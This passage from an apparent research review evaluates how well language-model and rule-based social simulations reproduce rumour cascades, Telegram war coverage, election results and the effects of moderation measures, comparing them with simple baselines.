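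The average error was about 30%. The simulation did not consistently overestimate or underestimate the cascades' size or maximum breadth, but it made them too shallow. Yang and colleagues attribute this to user profiles with little detail and a simple recommender, which reproduced broadcasts by large accounts better than sharing by intermediate users.

OASIS appears unbiased in size and breadth because the curves are averaged over all the rumours, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If two rumours each reached 100 people, but one simulation reaches 160 and the other 40, the average is right even though each simulation is wrong by 60%. Yang and colleagues warn readers about this. Their 30% figure avoids the problem because they calculated an error for each rumour before averaging. It suggests that OASIS often missed individual rumours by a wide margin.

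The depth of real cascades is also uncertain, because researchers have to infer who prompted each reshare. *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* rebuilt thousands of Vosoughi and colleagues' Twitter cascades under different assumptions. For cascades of more than about 100 users, two versions of the same cascade typically shared fewer than a fifth of their combined links. Cascades came out deeper when people were assumed to reshare from whoever posted most recently, and broader when they were assumed to reshare from large accounts. A simulated cascade might therefore look too shallow compared with one reconstruction and about right compared with another. Size is a safer measure because it only requires counting users.

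Yang and colleagues compared OASIS with versions of itself that lacked a recommender or realistic activity times, but not with a simple model such as independent cascade. We therefore can't tell from their result whether the language model improved on a fixed chance of resharing. They also compared different language models and recommenders on 28 of the same 198 rumours. If those comparisons influenced the final design, the rumours were not entirely held out.

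### Hateful posts on Bluesky

Huang included simpler models in a replay of four widely shared posts on the social network Bluesky from early 2026. Three were hateful posts aimed at transgender people, Muslims and diversity programmes, and the fourth was a harmless post about entertainment. The cascades ranged from 2,241 to 3,919 users.

In the full system, GPT-4o-mini received a user's profile, the post and a summary of which followed accounts had already reshared it. It estimated the probability that the user would reshare, and the program used that probability to decide at random whether they did. Huang had first asked the model to play the user, but it often refused to share hateful content. Huang compared the full system with four behavioural rules, such as making people more likely to reshare if they had engaged with toxic posts before, and three simpler language-model designs. The table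 shows average errors over the three hateful cascades.

| Measure | Most accurate of the eight designs | Its error | Error of the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of resharers hostile to the group (percentage points) | Language model without individual profiles | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Extra clustering of resharers by past engagement with toxic posts | Behavioural rule based on that engagement | 0.014 | 0.079 |
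| Structural virality | Language model without individual profiles | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Share of resharers from outside the author's community (percentage points) | Language model with profiles but no network information | 1.43 | 1.89 |

The full system was not the most accurate on any of the four measures. Huang argues that it offered the best balance among designs that used individual profiles, and that it alone could distinguish hateful from harmless content. From 98% to 100% of its simulated resharers were hostile in the hateful cascades, and none were hostile in the harmless one.

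That contrast is weaker evidence than it appears. The simulation included only people who had reshared each post in reality, and more than 97% of those who had reshared the hateful ones were hostile. Almost any selection from them would have the right share of hostile users, which is why all eight designs came within 1.4 percentage points of it. The prompt for GPT-4o-mini also specified that hostile users with a history of toxic engagement reshare inflammatory content at rates of 70–95%, so it supplied some of the behaviour that the replay was meant to test.

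Huang also used the independent cascade model to find the furthest a post could travel along follower links, by making every agent reshare the post once an account it followed had done so. The three hateful posts reached only 182 of 2,241 users, 407 of 2,714 and 712 of 2,929, or 8%, 15% and 24% of the real cascades. The harmless post reached 87%. Even a perfect model of how users decide would have missed most users in the hateful cascades, because those posts could not have reached them through follower links.

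Many of these users probably found the post through recommendations. On X, according to *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, at least half of the posts in the "For You" feed come from accounts the user doesn't follow. The missing information also affects the recorded shape of the cascades. If a user followed none of the earlier resharers, Huang assumed the user had reshared directly from the author. Between 84% and 93% of the users in the hateful cascades appear to have done so, but some may have seen the post through someone else.

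### Moderation in the Bluesky replay

Huang then tested four ways to limit the spread. In the table, a negative number means that the cascade grew.

| Intervention | Reduction in hateful cascades | Reduction in the harmless cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the post for 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| Hold the post for six hours | 42% | 13% |
| Remove the 10% of users most engaged with toxic posts | 10.2%, excluding one cascade | 5.7% |
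| Stop all spread after the first round of reshares | 11.7% | 74% |
| Add a warning label | −19.6% | 29.7% |

Huang modeled delays by simulating the whole cascade and then deleting every reshare from the first 30 minutes or six hours. The results for delays therefore depend on the strong assumption that those users would not reshare the post when it appeared, though many might.

Huang considers removing the most toxic users the most promising option on well-connected networks, but the results provide little evidence that these users were important amplifiers. The removal cut cascades by 7.5% and 12.9% in the two denser networks, and removing a tenth of the potential resharers would cut a cascade by about a tenth even if they had no influence on anybody else. In the third network, which had few follower links, the cascade grew after the removal. Huang attributes this to the fragility of a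 sparse network, but random variation between a few runs could also explain it.

Most surprisingly, warning labels increased the spread of hateful posts. Huang tried five wordings of the label, each in three positions within the prompt. The anti-transgender cascade grew by 29–48% in all 15 combinations, the one about diversity programmes grew by at least 1% in ten, and the anti-Muslim one hardly changed. The real anti-transgender cascade involved 2,241 people, but follower links could reach only 182 users in the simulation, so even 48% growth adds at most 59 people.

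Huang describes the growth as consistent with the implied-truth effect, in which labelling some false headlines makes people more likely to believe unlabelled ones. But here the labelled post itself spread further. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt described hostile users as often resharing inflammatory content, and a label calling a post harmful identifies it as inflammatory. Real users might also share a post in defiance of its label, but it would take an experiment with people to establish that.

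These patterns may not apply even to other hateful posts on Bluesky. Huang collected three more cascades, which began with more explicit posts. At most about 20% of the resharers were hostile, and many others supported the group under attack. These cascades were 24 to 38 steps deep, compared with four to six for the original three. The comparison of simulation designs did not include these three cascades.

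### A war on Telegram

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) replayed several months of news instead of a single post. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Iran and Israel. They calibrated the simulation on March to May 2025 and tested it on June to August. The test period included the war between Iran and Israel, which began on 13 June.

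The agents were 100 channels, each with a description, a typical posting schedule and eight examples of its own posts. The program replayed the real messages of another 20 official and state-media channels at their original times, so news of the war reached the agents, but they were not prompted to post more. TeleTwin therefore simulates how other channels respond to official news and does not predict the news itself. The language model, Qwen2.5, came out in 2024, so its training data could not have covered the war.

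During calibration, small changes to the prompt made the share of forwarded messages vary from 2% to 24%, while the real share was about 10%. Antonakaki and Ioannidis solved this by giving each channel a budget of forwards based on its past behaviour, so the model chose only which messages to forward.

For comparison, they built a simple reactive rule that drew each channel's new posts at random from its old ones and increased activity when official channels posted more. Doubling the number of official messages raised everyone else's activity by about 41%.

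| | TeleTwin | Reactive rule | Real channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the real daily number of messages about the conflict | 0.86 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Messages about the conflict on 13 June, relative to the previous week's median | 2.2 times | 1.4 times | 10.6 times |
| Share of all messages about the conflict | 52% | 22% | 27% |
| Share of cascades that reached at least four channels | 3.2% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
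| Channels in the largest cascade | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| Overlap with the real forwarding links | 0.22 | 0.43 | 1 |

TeleTwin predicted when attention would rise and fall better than it predicted by how much, and it greatly underestimated attention on the first day of the war. Correlation ignores scale, so it can be high despite this error. Anyone using such a model to prepare for a crisis would probably care most about the size of the peak.

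The response was weak partly because the agents already wrote too much about the conflict before the war. Where possible, half of each channel's example posts had been about it, whatever the channel's usual interests. Matching the examples to those interests raised the peak from 2.2 to 3.0 times the previous level, still far below 10.6. Antonakaki and Ioannidis report that they noticed the problem while examining the test period but chose the correction using data from May.

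The reactive rule was also a fairly weak baseline. Because it reused old posts, it could make channels post more but could not raise the share of posts about the war. A rule that also copied the rising share of official messages about the conflict might have narrowed the gap without a language model. The two versions of TeleTwin also ran only once each over these periods, because simulating three months took about 29 hours on a powerful processor.

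TeleTwin's agents forwarded slightly less often than real channels, but they tended to choose the same messages as one another, so its largest cascades were too big. Real channels relied more on their usual sources. Reusing those habits gave the simple rule about twice as much overlap with the real forwarding links.

### Detecting hidden campaigns

Antonakaki and Ioannidis built TeleTwin mainly to test software that looks for coordinated propaganda. On a real platform, nobody has a complete list of the coordinated channels, so it is hard to know how many a detector misses. The researchers therefore invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels, with fictional claims and ordinary-looking cover posts. They added these campaigns first to the real Telegram data and then to the simulation, without posting anything on Telegram.

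Each detector's score was the probability that it would rate a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection would score 1. In the real data, searching for identical text found every campaign that copied its messages but scored at most 0.53 when each channel reworded them, which a language model can do at almost no cost. Searching for simultaneous posts scored at least 0.95 when channels posted within five minutes of each other and about 0.5 when they spread their posts over six hours.

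Comparing the meaning of posts worked much better. It scored 1.00 for every campaign whose channels promoted its claims four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. When channels posted one vague claim a day, the score for reworded messages was still 0.94, but only about one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. Ordinary channels heavily outnumber campaign channels, so a few false alarms can fill the top of the list. When each channel also wrote in its own style, catching 80% of the campaign channels meant wrongly flagging 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 16% of pro-Russian ones and 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones.

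Inside TeleTwin, the same method scored only about 0.6 on a reworded campaign that it had detected perfectly in the real data. The simulated campaign channels published more cover posts, which made them harder to find, but the main problem was that the ordinary channels were too similar to one another. On a measure of how closely a channel's posts match those of other channels in meaning, the typical simulated channel scored 6.1 and the typical real one 0.14. All the agents were reacting to the same news with the same language model, so the whole population looked like a coordinated campaign.

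Tested only in the simulation, the detector would have seemed nearly useless. Adding artificial campaigns to real data tested it far better than simulating everything did. But TeleTwin can show how ordinary channels would react to a campaign, which the other method cannot. Ordinary channels repeated the campaign's claims in 31 posts in one run and 46 in another when some agents saw its posts in their feeds, and in no posts when no ordinary agent followed it. The real number could be much lower, since TeleTwin's agents converge on the same messages more than real channels do.

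### What recommendations and timing contribute

A replay can be more accurate when agents have more ways to find a post. *MIDSim* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) replayed discussions on Sina Weibo, RedNote and Twitter of a November 2025 leak about reviewers for ICLR, an AI conference. Its agents could find posts through followed accounts, notifications, recommendations and searches. Combining social connections with recommendations and searches gave the best results on all three platforms. Recommendations and searches alone worked better than social connections alone on RedNote and Twitter, but worse on Weibo.

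The full simulation's error in the total number of shares and comments was between 2% and 7%, while the independent cascade model was off by 62% on Twitter and 82% on RedNote. But Liu and colleagues left the simple models at their default settings and restricted them to social links. In their own simulation, the chance of seeing posts from followed accounts was 100% on Weibo and RedNote but 5.5% on Twitter. Such a specific figure suggests that they tuned it to fit the data, and the comparison would be fairer if they had tuned the simple models too. The simulated comments also missed some of the opposing views in the real discussion, even when the total was accurate.

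A replay can also get its timing from something other than its agents. *POSIM* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) simulated three controversies on Weibo from 2025. Its clock activates more agents after a burst of posts or a major development, and the researchers entered the real developments by hand at the times they occurred. In a controversy about a public figure's luxury earrings, the correlation between simulated and real activity was 0.809 with language-model agents and 0.808 with agents that followed simple rules. When the researchers kept the language model but activated the same number of agents at every step, the correlation fell to 0.235.

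The clock accounted for most of the match in that case. The language model had a clearer advantage in reproducing the mix of posts, comments and reposts, and it modestly improved the timing in the other two controversies (from 0.68 to 0.75 and from 0.66 to 0.73). Reporting results with and without each component makes it possible to separate these effects.

### People who saw the post and ignored it

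Yang et al., Huang et al. and Liu et al. all built their agents from people who took part in the real event, which leaves out everyone who saw the post and did nothing. If 1,000 people saw a post and 40 reshared it, a replay with only those 40 would be most accurate when its agents almost always reshared, although the real rate was 4%. In a full population, the same agents would spread nearly everything. Selecting users this way also builds most of the answer into the replay, because the researchers have already identified who will act.

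The choice of posts creates a similar problem, because the replayed rumours spread much further than most posts do. The smallest Twitter rumour that Yang and colleagues replayed involved about 100 users, whereas the average cascade in Goel and colleagues' data contained 1.3 posts. *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* reports that 84,221 of the roughly 126,000 cascades collected by Vosoughi and colleagues had no retweets. A simulator that made every post go viral could do well on a test set of viral posts. To estimate the harm from a flood of AI-written content, a simulator must also show when posts fail to spread, since most of that content would presumably get little attention.

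When a simulation replays an old event, the language model may already have read about it. The Twitter15 and Twitter16 rumours are about a decade old, and Llama 3 may have learned which ones became famous. The newer replays mostly avoid this problem, although one of the Weibo controversies began with an incident in 2023. Personas can also leak later information to the model. Huang inferred each user's views from up to 30 recent posts, and some of those may date from after the cascade. Zhang and colleagues used only posts from before the start of their simulation.

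### A stronger replay test

None of these studies combines all the safeguards that its data would need. A stronger test could work as follows:

1. Draw posts at random from a period after the language model's training ended, including posts that nobody reshared.
2. Obtain the platform's records of who saw each post, and create agents for those who ignored it as well as those who shared it.
3. Build personas from earlier material only, calibrate the simulation on earlier posts and fix every setting before examining the test posts.
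4. Calibrate simple models on the same data, with the same information about exposure.
5. Run each model many times and publish its errors for individual posts, with separate figures for the total, the timing and the peak.

The second step depends on the platforms, and even their records would not show which of several exposures prompted a reshare. The test should give more weight to the cascade's size and timing than to the exact tree of reshares, or compare the simulation with several plausible trees.

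A replay meant to support decisions about moderation should also include a change with a measured effect. Suppose a platform randomly adds labels to half of a set of posts, and the labelled posts average 900 reshares while the others average 1,000. A simulation that produces 1,170 with labels and 1,300 without them is 30% too high in both cases but correctly predicts a 10% reduction. Another might match the unlabelled posts exactly but predict that labels have no effect. The second simulation would look better in a replay of the unlabelled posts alone, but the first would be more useful to a platform deciding whether to use labels.

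## Forecasts made in advance: the predictive record of social simulation

Modellers who know how a past event ended can adjust a simulation of it, perhaps without meaning to, until it gives the right answer. A forecast made in advance rules this out. So does a test in which organisers withhold the outcome from the modellers, unless the simulation uses a language model whose training data may include accounts of the event. In either case, the forecast should also beat simpler methods, such as assuming that next week will look like this one.

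### Predicting activity on GitHub, Reddit and Twitter

DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a very large test of this kind through its SocialSim programme. *Massive Multi-Agent Data-Driven Simulations of the GitHub Ecosystem* (Blythe, Bollenbacher and colleagues, 2019) describes a challenge to simulate activity on GitHub, where programmers share code in collections called repositories. Using data from August 2017 and the second half of January 2018, teams had to simulate the site's activity in February 2018, including who did what to which repository and when. The task involved about 3 million users, 6 million repositories and 30 million actions.

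Blythe and colleagues compared six models. The simplest copied the last two weeks of activity and changed the dates. Three others gave each user a constant rate of activity and chose actions mainly from that user's own past behaviour. The remaining two inferred general patterns across users, one with machine learning and the other with a statistical model of how people choose repositories.

No model was the most accurate on every measure. Copying the last two weeks of activity gave one of the two lowest errors for the daily number of contributors to a repository. It also predicted the 500 most popular repositories relatively well, though about 30% of them change each month, but it was poor at predicting how many issues (bug reports and requests) each repository would attract. The models based on each user's own habits were the most successful overall. In one of them, users also found repositories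 through popular neighbours, but this form of social influence improved the predictions little.

Past habits predict behaviour well when it changes slowly, which Blythe and colleagues say is the case on GitHub. They can't predict what new users will do, and new users accounted for almost 20% of recent activity. A model that assumes everyone carries on as before also can't predict how people will respond to something new, such as a surge in AI-written posts.

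SocialSim later set a challenge that linked GitHub with Twitter and Reddit. Murić, Tregubov and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale Agent-based Simulations of Online Social Networks*, used machine learning to estimate when each agent would act, given its history and what it could currently see. They report the best performance of all participants across a broad range of measures. Their best model also represented system-wide bursts of activity explicitly instead of relying on the agents to generate them. The clock in the Weibo replays played a similar role. Other teams, including the one behind *Deep Agent* (2020), also entered agent-based models. Beating other entrants, however, does not show that a simulation beats a simple statistical method.

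DARPA compared forecasts with a simple "shifted baseline", which repeats the most recent stretch of activity, but reviewers of the resulting papers kept asking for a comparison with ARIMA, a standard technique that extrapolates from recent values and recent forecasting errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Baselines for Forecasting Social Media Timeseries* (Ng, Mubang and colleagues, 2022) tested both, along with a Hawkes process, in which each post temporarily raises the rate of further posts. The test used hourly activity on 15 political topics on Twitter and YouTube. The shifted baseline was hard to beat for the next day, ARIMA was better at predicting total volume over a longer period, and the Hawkes process was better at predicting rises and falls in activity.

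The choice of error measure can change which method looks best. Suppose a topic attracts 10 posts an hour for a day, except for one hour with 130. A forecast that predicts the burst at the right size but one hour late has a root-mean-square error of 35 posts. A flat forecast of 15 posts an hour has an error of only 24, even though it predicts no burst.

Forecasts that repeat past activity are least accurate when outside events drive the discussion. In the Venezuelan part of Ng and colleagues' data, the methods learned from the reaction to Juan Guaidó's January 2019 declaration as interim president, then had to forecast the reaction to violent stand-offs over humanitarian aid a month later. A sudden influence campaign would be a similar shock, and a good simulation would add the most in such cases.

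*Simulating User-Level Twitter Activity with XGBoost and Probabilistic Hybrid Models* (2022) reports that VAM, a machine-learning system that DARPA partly funded, considerably outperformed a set of simple baselines at predicting both the amount of activity and which users would interact. But VAM first predicts the total amount of activity and then assigns it to users, so its results show that activity is partly predictable, not that simulating interaction between people makes it predictable.

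### Artificial societies with known rules

When a forecast of a real society fails, researchers can't check their model against the society's true rules. DARPA's Ground Truth programme avoided this problem by studying simulated societies. Some teams built the societies and kept the rules secret. Other teams collected data from them, much as social scientists run surveys and experiments, then tried to work out what caused the inhabitants' behaviour, predict what would happen next, and recommend actions to achieve a given goal. The organisers knew the rules and could run each society forward, so they could score all three tasks.

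Asmeret Naugle and colleagues analysed the results in 2022 and found some evidence that performance depended on the society's complexity and on how well a team understood cause and effect within it. They found no evidence that more data helped. The analysis covered only a few teams and societies, so it could have missed a modest benefit from more data. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that larger datasets from platforms would be enough to make social simulations predictive.

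### Economic forecasts

Agent-based models have a better record in economics. The first to use real data on a whole economy was Barbara Bergmann's 1974 model of the United States, which fit official statistics from 1967 to 1970. According to *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), the most influential recent model was published in 2023 by Sebastian Poledna and colleagues. It represents the Austrian economy at full scale, and the researchers tested it on periods they had not used to build it.

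The agent-based model's forecasts could compete with those of two standard tools: vector autoregressions, which extrapolate the statistical relationships between quantities such as output and inflation, and dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models, which derive the economy's path from the decisions of idealised households and firms. An agent-based model can also show how a shock passes from one industry to another.

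Much of the success of Poledna and colleagues' model may come from its input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) argues that the tables make the forecasts accurate and that the agents' behavioural rules hardly matter. Its model of Austria uses the same kind of table but very different rules, under which firms enter the market, compete and fail, and it also produces competitive GDP forecasts.

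*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024), which covers 38 countries, gives more credit to the rules. It reports that its model, which has more realistic rules, more detailed data and systematically calibrated parameters, had smaller errors than the earlier Austrian model. The two studies may not conflict, because better data and calibration could account for much of the improvement. Neither model predicted Austrian investment well between 2015 and 2018.

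Statisticians regularly compile input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, such as what steelmakers buy from mining companies. No such table exists for opinion, because nobody measures how much each group of citizens hears from every other group and how much of it they believe. Modelers of AI influence have to assume these flows or infer them from follower links, which miss much of what people see.

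### Simulated voters in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 US midterm elections let researchers test simulated voters on results that no language model could have seen in training. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 competitive races. Verasight drew 1,000 personas for each state from a detailed statistical breakdown of the population, adjusted to match the 2024 election result and 2026 figures on party identification. GPT-6 Sol then estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and later compared them with polling averages from the day of the freeze. The last row of the table is calculated from the first two.

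| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root-mean-square, points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average error in favour of Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |
| Typical error after subtracting the average error (points) | 6.0 | 5.1 |

The polls were an easy standard to beat. According to *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026), they correctly predicted a Democratic wave but underestimated its size. The simulated voters underestimated it even more. Adjusting the personas to match the 2024 election, which Donald Trump won, may have contributed. Subtracting each method's average error removes about half of the simulation's disadvantage, so the two methods were closer at judging which states would be better or worse than average for each party.

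The simulated voters mostly got the direction of differences between demographic groups right but underestimated their size. They were least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. GPT-3 was also less accurate for independents in Argyle and colleagues' study of earlier elections.

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits from the conclusion that simulated surveys are worse. The comparison also uses preliminary returns from one election, in which a national swing affected all 14 races at once, so a difference of one correctly called winner means little.

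A second test erred in the opposite direction. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) simulated voting for the House of Representatives with personas that had biographies, memories of important events and, in some cases, exposure to news. It estimated that Democrats led the national vote by 18.7 points, when the polling average was 8.7, and described leftward bias as a persistent problem. The final polls also showed a lead of about nine points (Political Wire, *The Polls Found a New Way to Be Wrong*, 2026), but by 22 November the count showed a lead of 14.1 points (Political Wire, *A Landslide by Any Measure*, 2026).

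The simulation missed by 4.6 points and the polling average by 5.4. This is weak evidence for simulated voters because it concerns one number in one election. Jonaitis and colleagues also found that personas with only demographic details gave a less Democratic result. If some designs lean left and others lean right, one of them will often be close to the actual result by luck, and nobody will know beforehand which one to trust.

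### Judging claims of accuracy

A few good results are easy to find. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a report for Verasight, Morris, Leff and Enns found that a simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. A company that published only the first two results could advertise 98% accuracy. But pollsters ask those two questions constantly, so copying the most recent poll might have worked just as well.

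Tests on past elections can also make a simulation look more accurate than it is. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) simulated Czech voters in the 2021 parliamentary election, and its best results were about as accurate as late pre-election polls. However, the language models were released years after the election, so the study had to examine separately what they had learned about the outcome in training. In a stricter test, GPT-4's predictions of survey experiments remained accurate for studies published after its training data ended.

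*AI polls are fake polls* makes the more basic objection that a poll collects new information about what people think, while a simulated sample does not. If opinion changes for a reason that appears in neither the training data nor the prompt, simulated voters can't reflect the change. *Artificially intelligent opinion polling* describes a method that avoids this problem by using the recent posts of real social media users. A language model infers the users' characteristics and voting behaviour from their posts, and statistical adjustments turn the results into estimates for each state. However, the users who post about politics are a very unrepresentative sample.

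### The role of chance

Even a perfect model of every individual would leave some outcomes unpredictable, because small chance differences grow when people copy one another. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts demonstrated this in the Music Lab experiments, published in 2006. About 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw no download counts. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight separate "worlds", where visitors saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

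Every world started with the same songs, no downloads and a similar mix of people, but the results diverged. One song ranked 26th among visitors who saw no download counts, yet it came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A simulation with perfectly realistic listeners could have produced all eight rankings without predicting which one a particular world would get.

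In a later experiment that more closely resembles an influence campaign, Salganik and Watts inverted the download counts so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the very best songs eventually recovered. The manipulation thus shifted popularity in a fairly consistent direction, even though a single song's success depends heavily on luck.

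Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, studied how far luck limits forecasts of cascade size on Twitter, using only information available before each post appeared. Many other studies had reported high accuracy by "peeking", or observing the first reshares and then predicting the rest. Peeking can help a platform react to a post that is already spreading, but it can't show in advance which kinds of post will spread.

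The researchers trained their models on three weeks of posts from February 2015 and tested them on the following week. The full dataset contained 852 million posts with links. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in cascade size that a forecast explains, which is 0 for a forecast that always gives the average and 1 for a perfect one. Forecasts based on the content had an R² below 0.05, even when they included how well the same link had done before. Those based on basic information about the user, such as the number of followers, reached almost 0.2. Adding the user's past success raised R² to 0.42, or 0.48 for posts with complete data, and further information barely increased it.

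More than half of the variation remained unexplained. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that better data or methods might explain more. A current language model, for instance, could capture a post's content far better than the topic labels they used. To look for a limit that no method could overcome, the researchers also simulated cascades on a network of 7 million users, where they knew exactly how contagious every post was. Forecasts could then explain much more than 48% of the variation under some conditions. But even small errors in that knowledge, or slight differences in contagiousness between posts, reduced accuracy substantially.

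The simple cascades from the section on mathematical models show how differences between posts can make cascades harder to predict. With a reproduction number of 0.8, cascades average 5 posts, with a standard deviation of about 10. With 0.96, they average 25, with a standard deviation of about 120. If half of all posts were of each kind and a forecaster knew which were which, the R² for predicting cascade size would still be only about 0.01, because the cascades from the more contagious posts vary so much in size. Real cascades are easier to predict than this partly because some accounts have far more followers than others.

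### Predicting averages, distributions and directions

Much of this luck averages out over many posts. In the same example, the average size of 10,000 cascades would be 15 posts, with a standard error of about 0.9. If a platform made everyone 10% less likely to reshare, the average would fall to 5.5. A forecaster could predict that drop quite precisely even if they could hardly predict any single cascade.

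Martin and colleagues cite an earlier Twitter study that explained only about a third of the variation in the sizes of individual cascades, but whose predictions matched the actual sizes almost perfectly on average, with an R² of about 0.98. A simulation of AI influence may therefore be able to estimate the total reach of a million machine-written posts even if it cannot predict which ones will go viral.

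Averages are less useful when a single event could cause most of the harm, such as a false story just before a close election. The simulation then has to produce a distribution of outcomes, which might include a 5% chance that at least one false story reaches 10 million people. Researchers can't tell from one election whether that figure is right. They would need to collect many such forecasts and check that events given a 5% chance happen about one time in 20. Jonaitis and colleagues list calibrating uncertainty among the unsolved problems of simulated polling.

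For many decisions, it is enough to know whether an intervention would help and roughly by how much. This can be easier to predict than the outcome itself, because an error that shifts the results equally with and without the intervention cancels out when the two are compared. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) recommends changing one part of a simulation at a time, checking that the outcome moves in a consistent direction across repeated runs and reworded prompts, and reporting the full range of results instead of selected runs.

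The direction of a simulated effect can be consistent and still be wrong. In Huang's Bluesky replay, for example, warning labels increased the spread of one hateful post regardless of how the labels were worded, but the prompt may have caused this.

Forecasts of direction need a baseline too. If eight out of ten measures that platforms try reduce the spread of false claims, someone who always predicts a reduction will be right 80% of the time. A simulation with the same score would add nothing unless it could identify the two measures that fail. The SocialSim and midterm forecasts don't show whether simulations can do this, because they predicted what people would do without any intervention.

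## Simulating moderation, fact-checking and regulation

To estimate the effect of a moderation rule, a modeller runs many pairs of simulations, with only the rule differing within each pair, and averages the difference in outcome.

In the simple cascade formula, a post with a reproduction number of 0.5 gets one reshare on average. If a warning makes everyone 30% less likely to reshare it, the reproduction number falls to 0.35 and the average number of reshares to 0.35/0.65 = 0.54. Total reshares fall by 46%, more than the 30% change in individual behaviour, because each prevented reshare also prevents those that would have followed it.

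Common measures enter a model in different places:

| Measure | Rule-based model | LLM simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to consider accuracy | Lower chance of sharing | Extra text in every agent's prompt |
| Label or fact-check | Lower chance of sharing after a delay | Extra text attached to the post |
| Removal | Spread stops at a set time | The program deletes the post |
| Account ban | The program deletes the agent | The program deletes the agent |
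| New ranking | Different chances of seeing each post | Different posts, or a different order, in the prompt |

In a rule-based model, the modeller sets how strongly a label affects an individual, ideally based on experimental results. In an LLM simulation, the language model determines this, so any unrealistic reaction to the label becomes part of the estimated effect.

### Combining modest measures

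Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, used a rule-based model fitted to the 2020 US election. From 1.04 billion election-related tweets, they identified bursts of posts about false or misleading stories, and kept 454 bursts with about 10.5 million posts. The model has no network. It predicts the number of posts in each five-minute interval from a quantity called virality, v:

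expected posts = exp(α + βv)

In each interval, v decays a little and then grows by the logarithm of the combined follower count of everyone who has just posted. The researchers estimated α, β and the decay rate separately for each burst, then simulated all the bursts 500 times under each policy.

| Simulated policy | Reduction in posts |
|---|---|
| Remove all posts about a false story after 30 minutes | 94% |
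| Remove them after four hours | 56% |
| Reduce v by 10% after four hours (a "circuit breaker") | 45% |
| Make everyone 10% less likely to share | 26% |
| Make everyone 20% less likely to share | 40% |
| Ban verified accounts that spread three false stories | 13% |
| Modest combination | 53% |
| Stronger combination | 63% |

The modest combination made everyone 10% less likely to share, excluded accounts that Twitter later removed, and banned verified accounts and those with over 100,000 followers after three false stories. It also applied the circuit breaker to 5% of the bursts after two hours, and removed a fifth of those after four hours. Removing everything quickly would work better, but no platform could check every story within 30 minutes.

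Combining measures helps because each one has diminishing returns. Cutting individual sharing by 10% instead of 5% prevented another 11% of posts, but cutting it by 40% instead of 20% prevented only another 15%. The effects of measures that act on different things can also multiply. If the 10% cut in sharing and the ban on verified accounts worked independently, together they would leave 0.74 × 0.87 = 0.64 of the posts, a reduction of 36%. The circuit breaker could add only a few percentage points because it covered few bursts. The rest of the combined reduction presumably came from the other bans and from feedback between the measures.

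The circuit breaker is stronger than its 10% figure suggests. Because v is built from logarithms, cutting the contribution of 100,000 followers by 10% reduces it to the contribution of about 32,000 followers, whereas the 10% reduction in sharing leaves 90,000. This helps to explain why a 10% breaker did almost as well as complete removal at the same time.

Without any policy, the model produced 10.8 million posts, close to the real total. This match was likely because Bak-Coleman and colleagues had kept only bursts whose totals the model could reproduce. They acknowledge that nobody has tested the predicted effects of the policies, and doing so would require Twitter to apply the policies to millions of users.

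### Fact-checking among language-model agents

*MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of fact-checking in a simulated network that started with 50 agents and grew over 40 steps. About a tenth of the posts were false news stories. Under third-party checking, a separate language model reviewed five posts per step and removed any it judged false with at least 90% confidence. Under community checking, the agents wrote notes on misleading posts and rated one another's notes. The combined system used both methods but needed only 70% confidence to remove a post that had notes. It was the best of the three at identifying false posts without flagging true ones.

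To test the agents' realism, the researchers showed 30 posts to 204 people and to agents with matching personas. People and agents did not differ significantly in likes or comments, but people shared significantly more posts than agents did. The test gives little support to the simulated effects of moderation, because sharing matters most for spread and the test did not include fact-checks.

False news did not spread faster than true news in the simulation, contrary to what Vosoughi and colleagues found on Twitter. Even without fact-checking, false posts received only 2–3% of all likes, shares and comments, so there was little engagement for fact-checking to prevent. Liu and colleagues suggest that the agents avoid claims they are unsure about, and that safety training makes language models less likely to pass on doubtful content.

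The researchers conclude that all three kinds of fact-checking suppress misinformation, but their counts show a more complicated pattern. The table gives the total number of likes, shares and comments on false posts, with their percentage of all engagement in brackets.

| Model playing the users | No fact-checking | Third-party | Community | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 149 (2.3%) | 736 (4.8%) | 125 (1.3%) | 395 (2.9%) |
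| GPT-4o | 12 (3.4%) | 374 (5.1%) | 35 (3.0%) | 249 (3.4%) |
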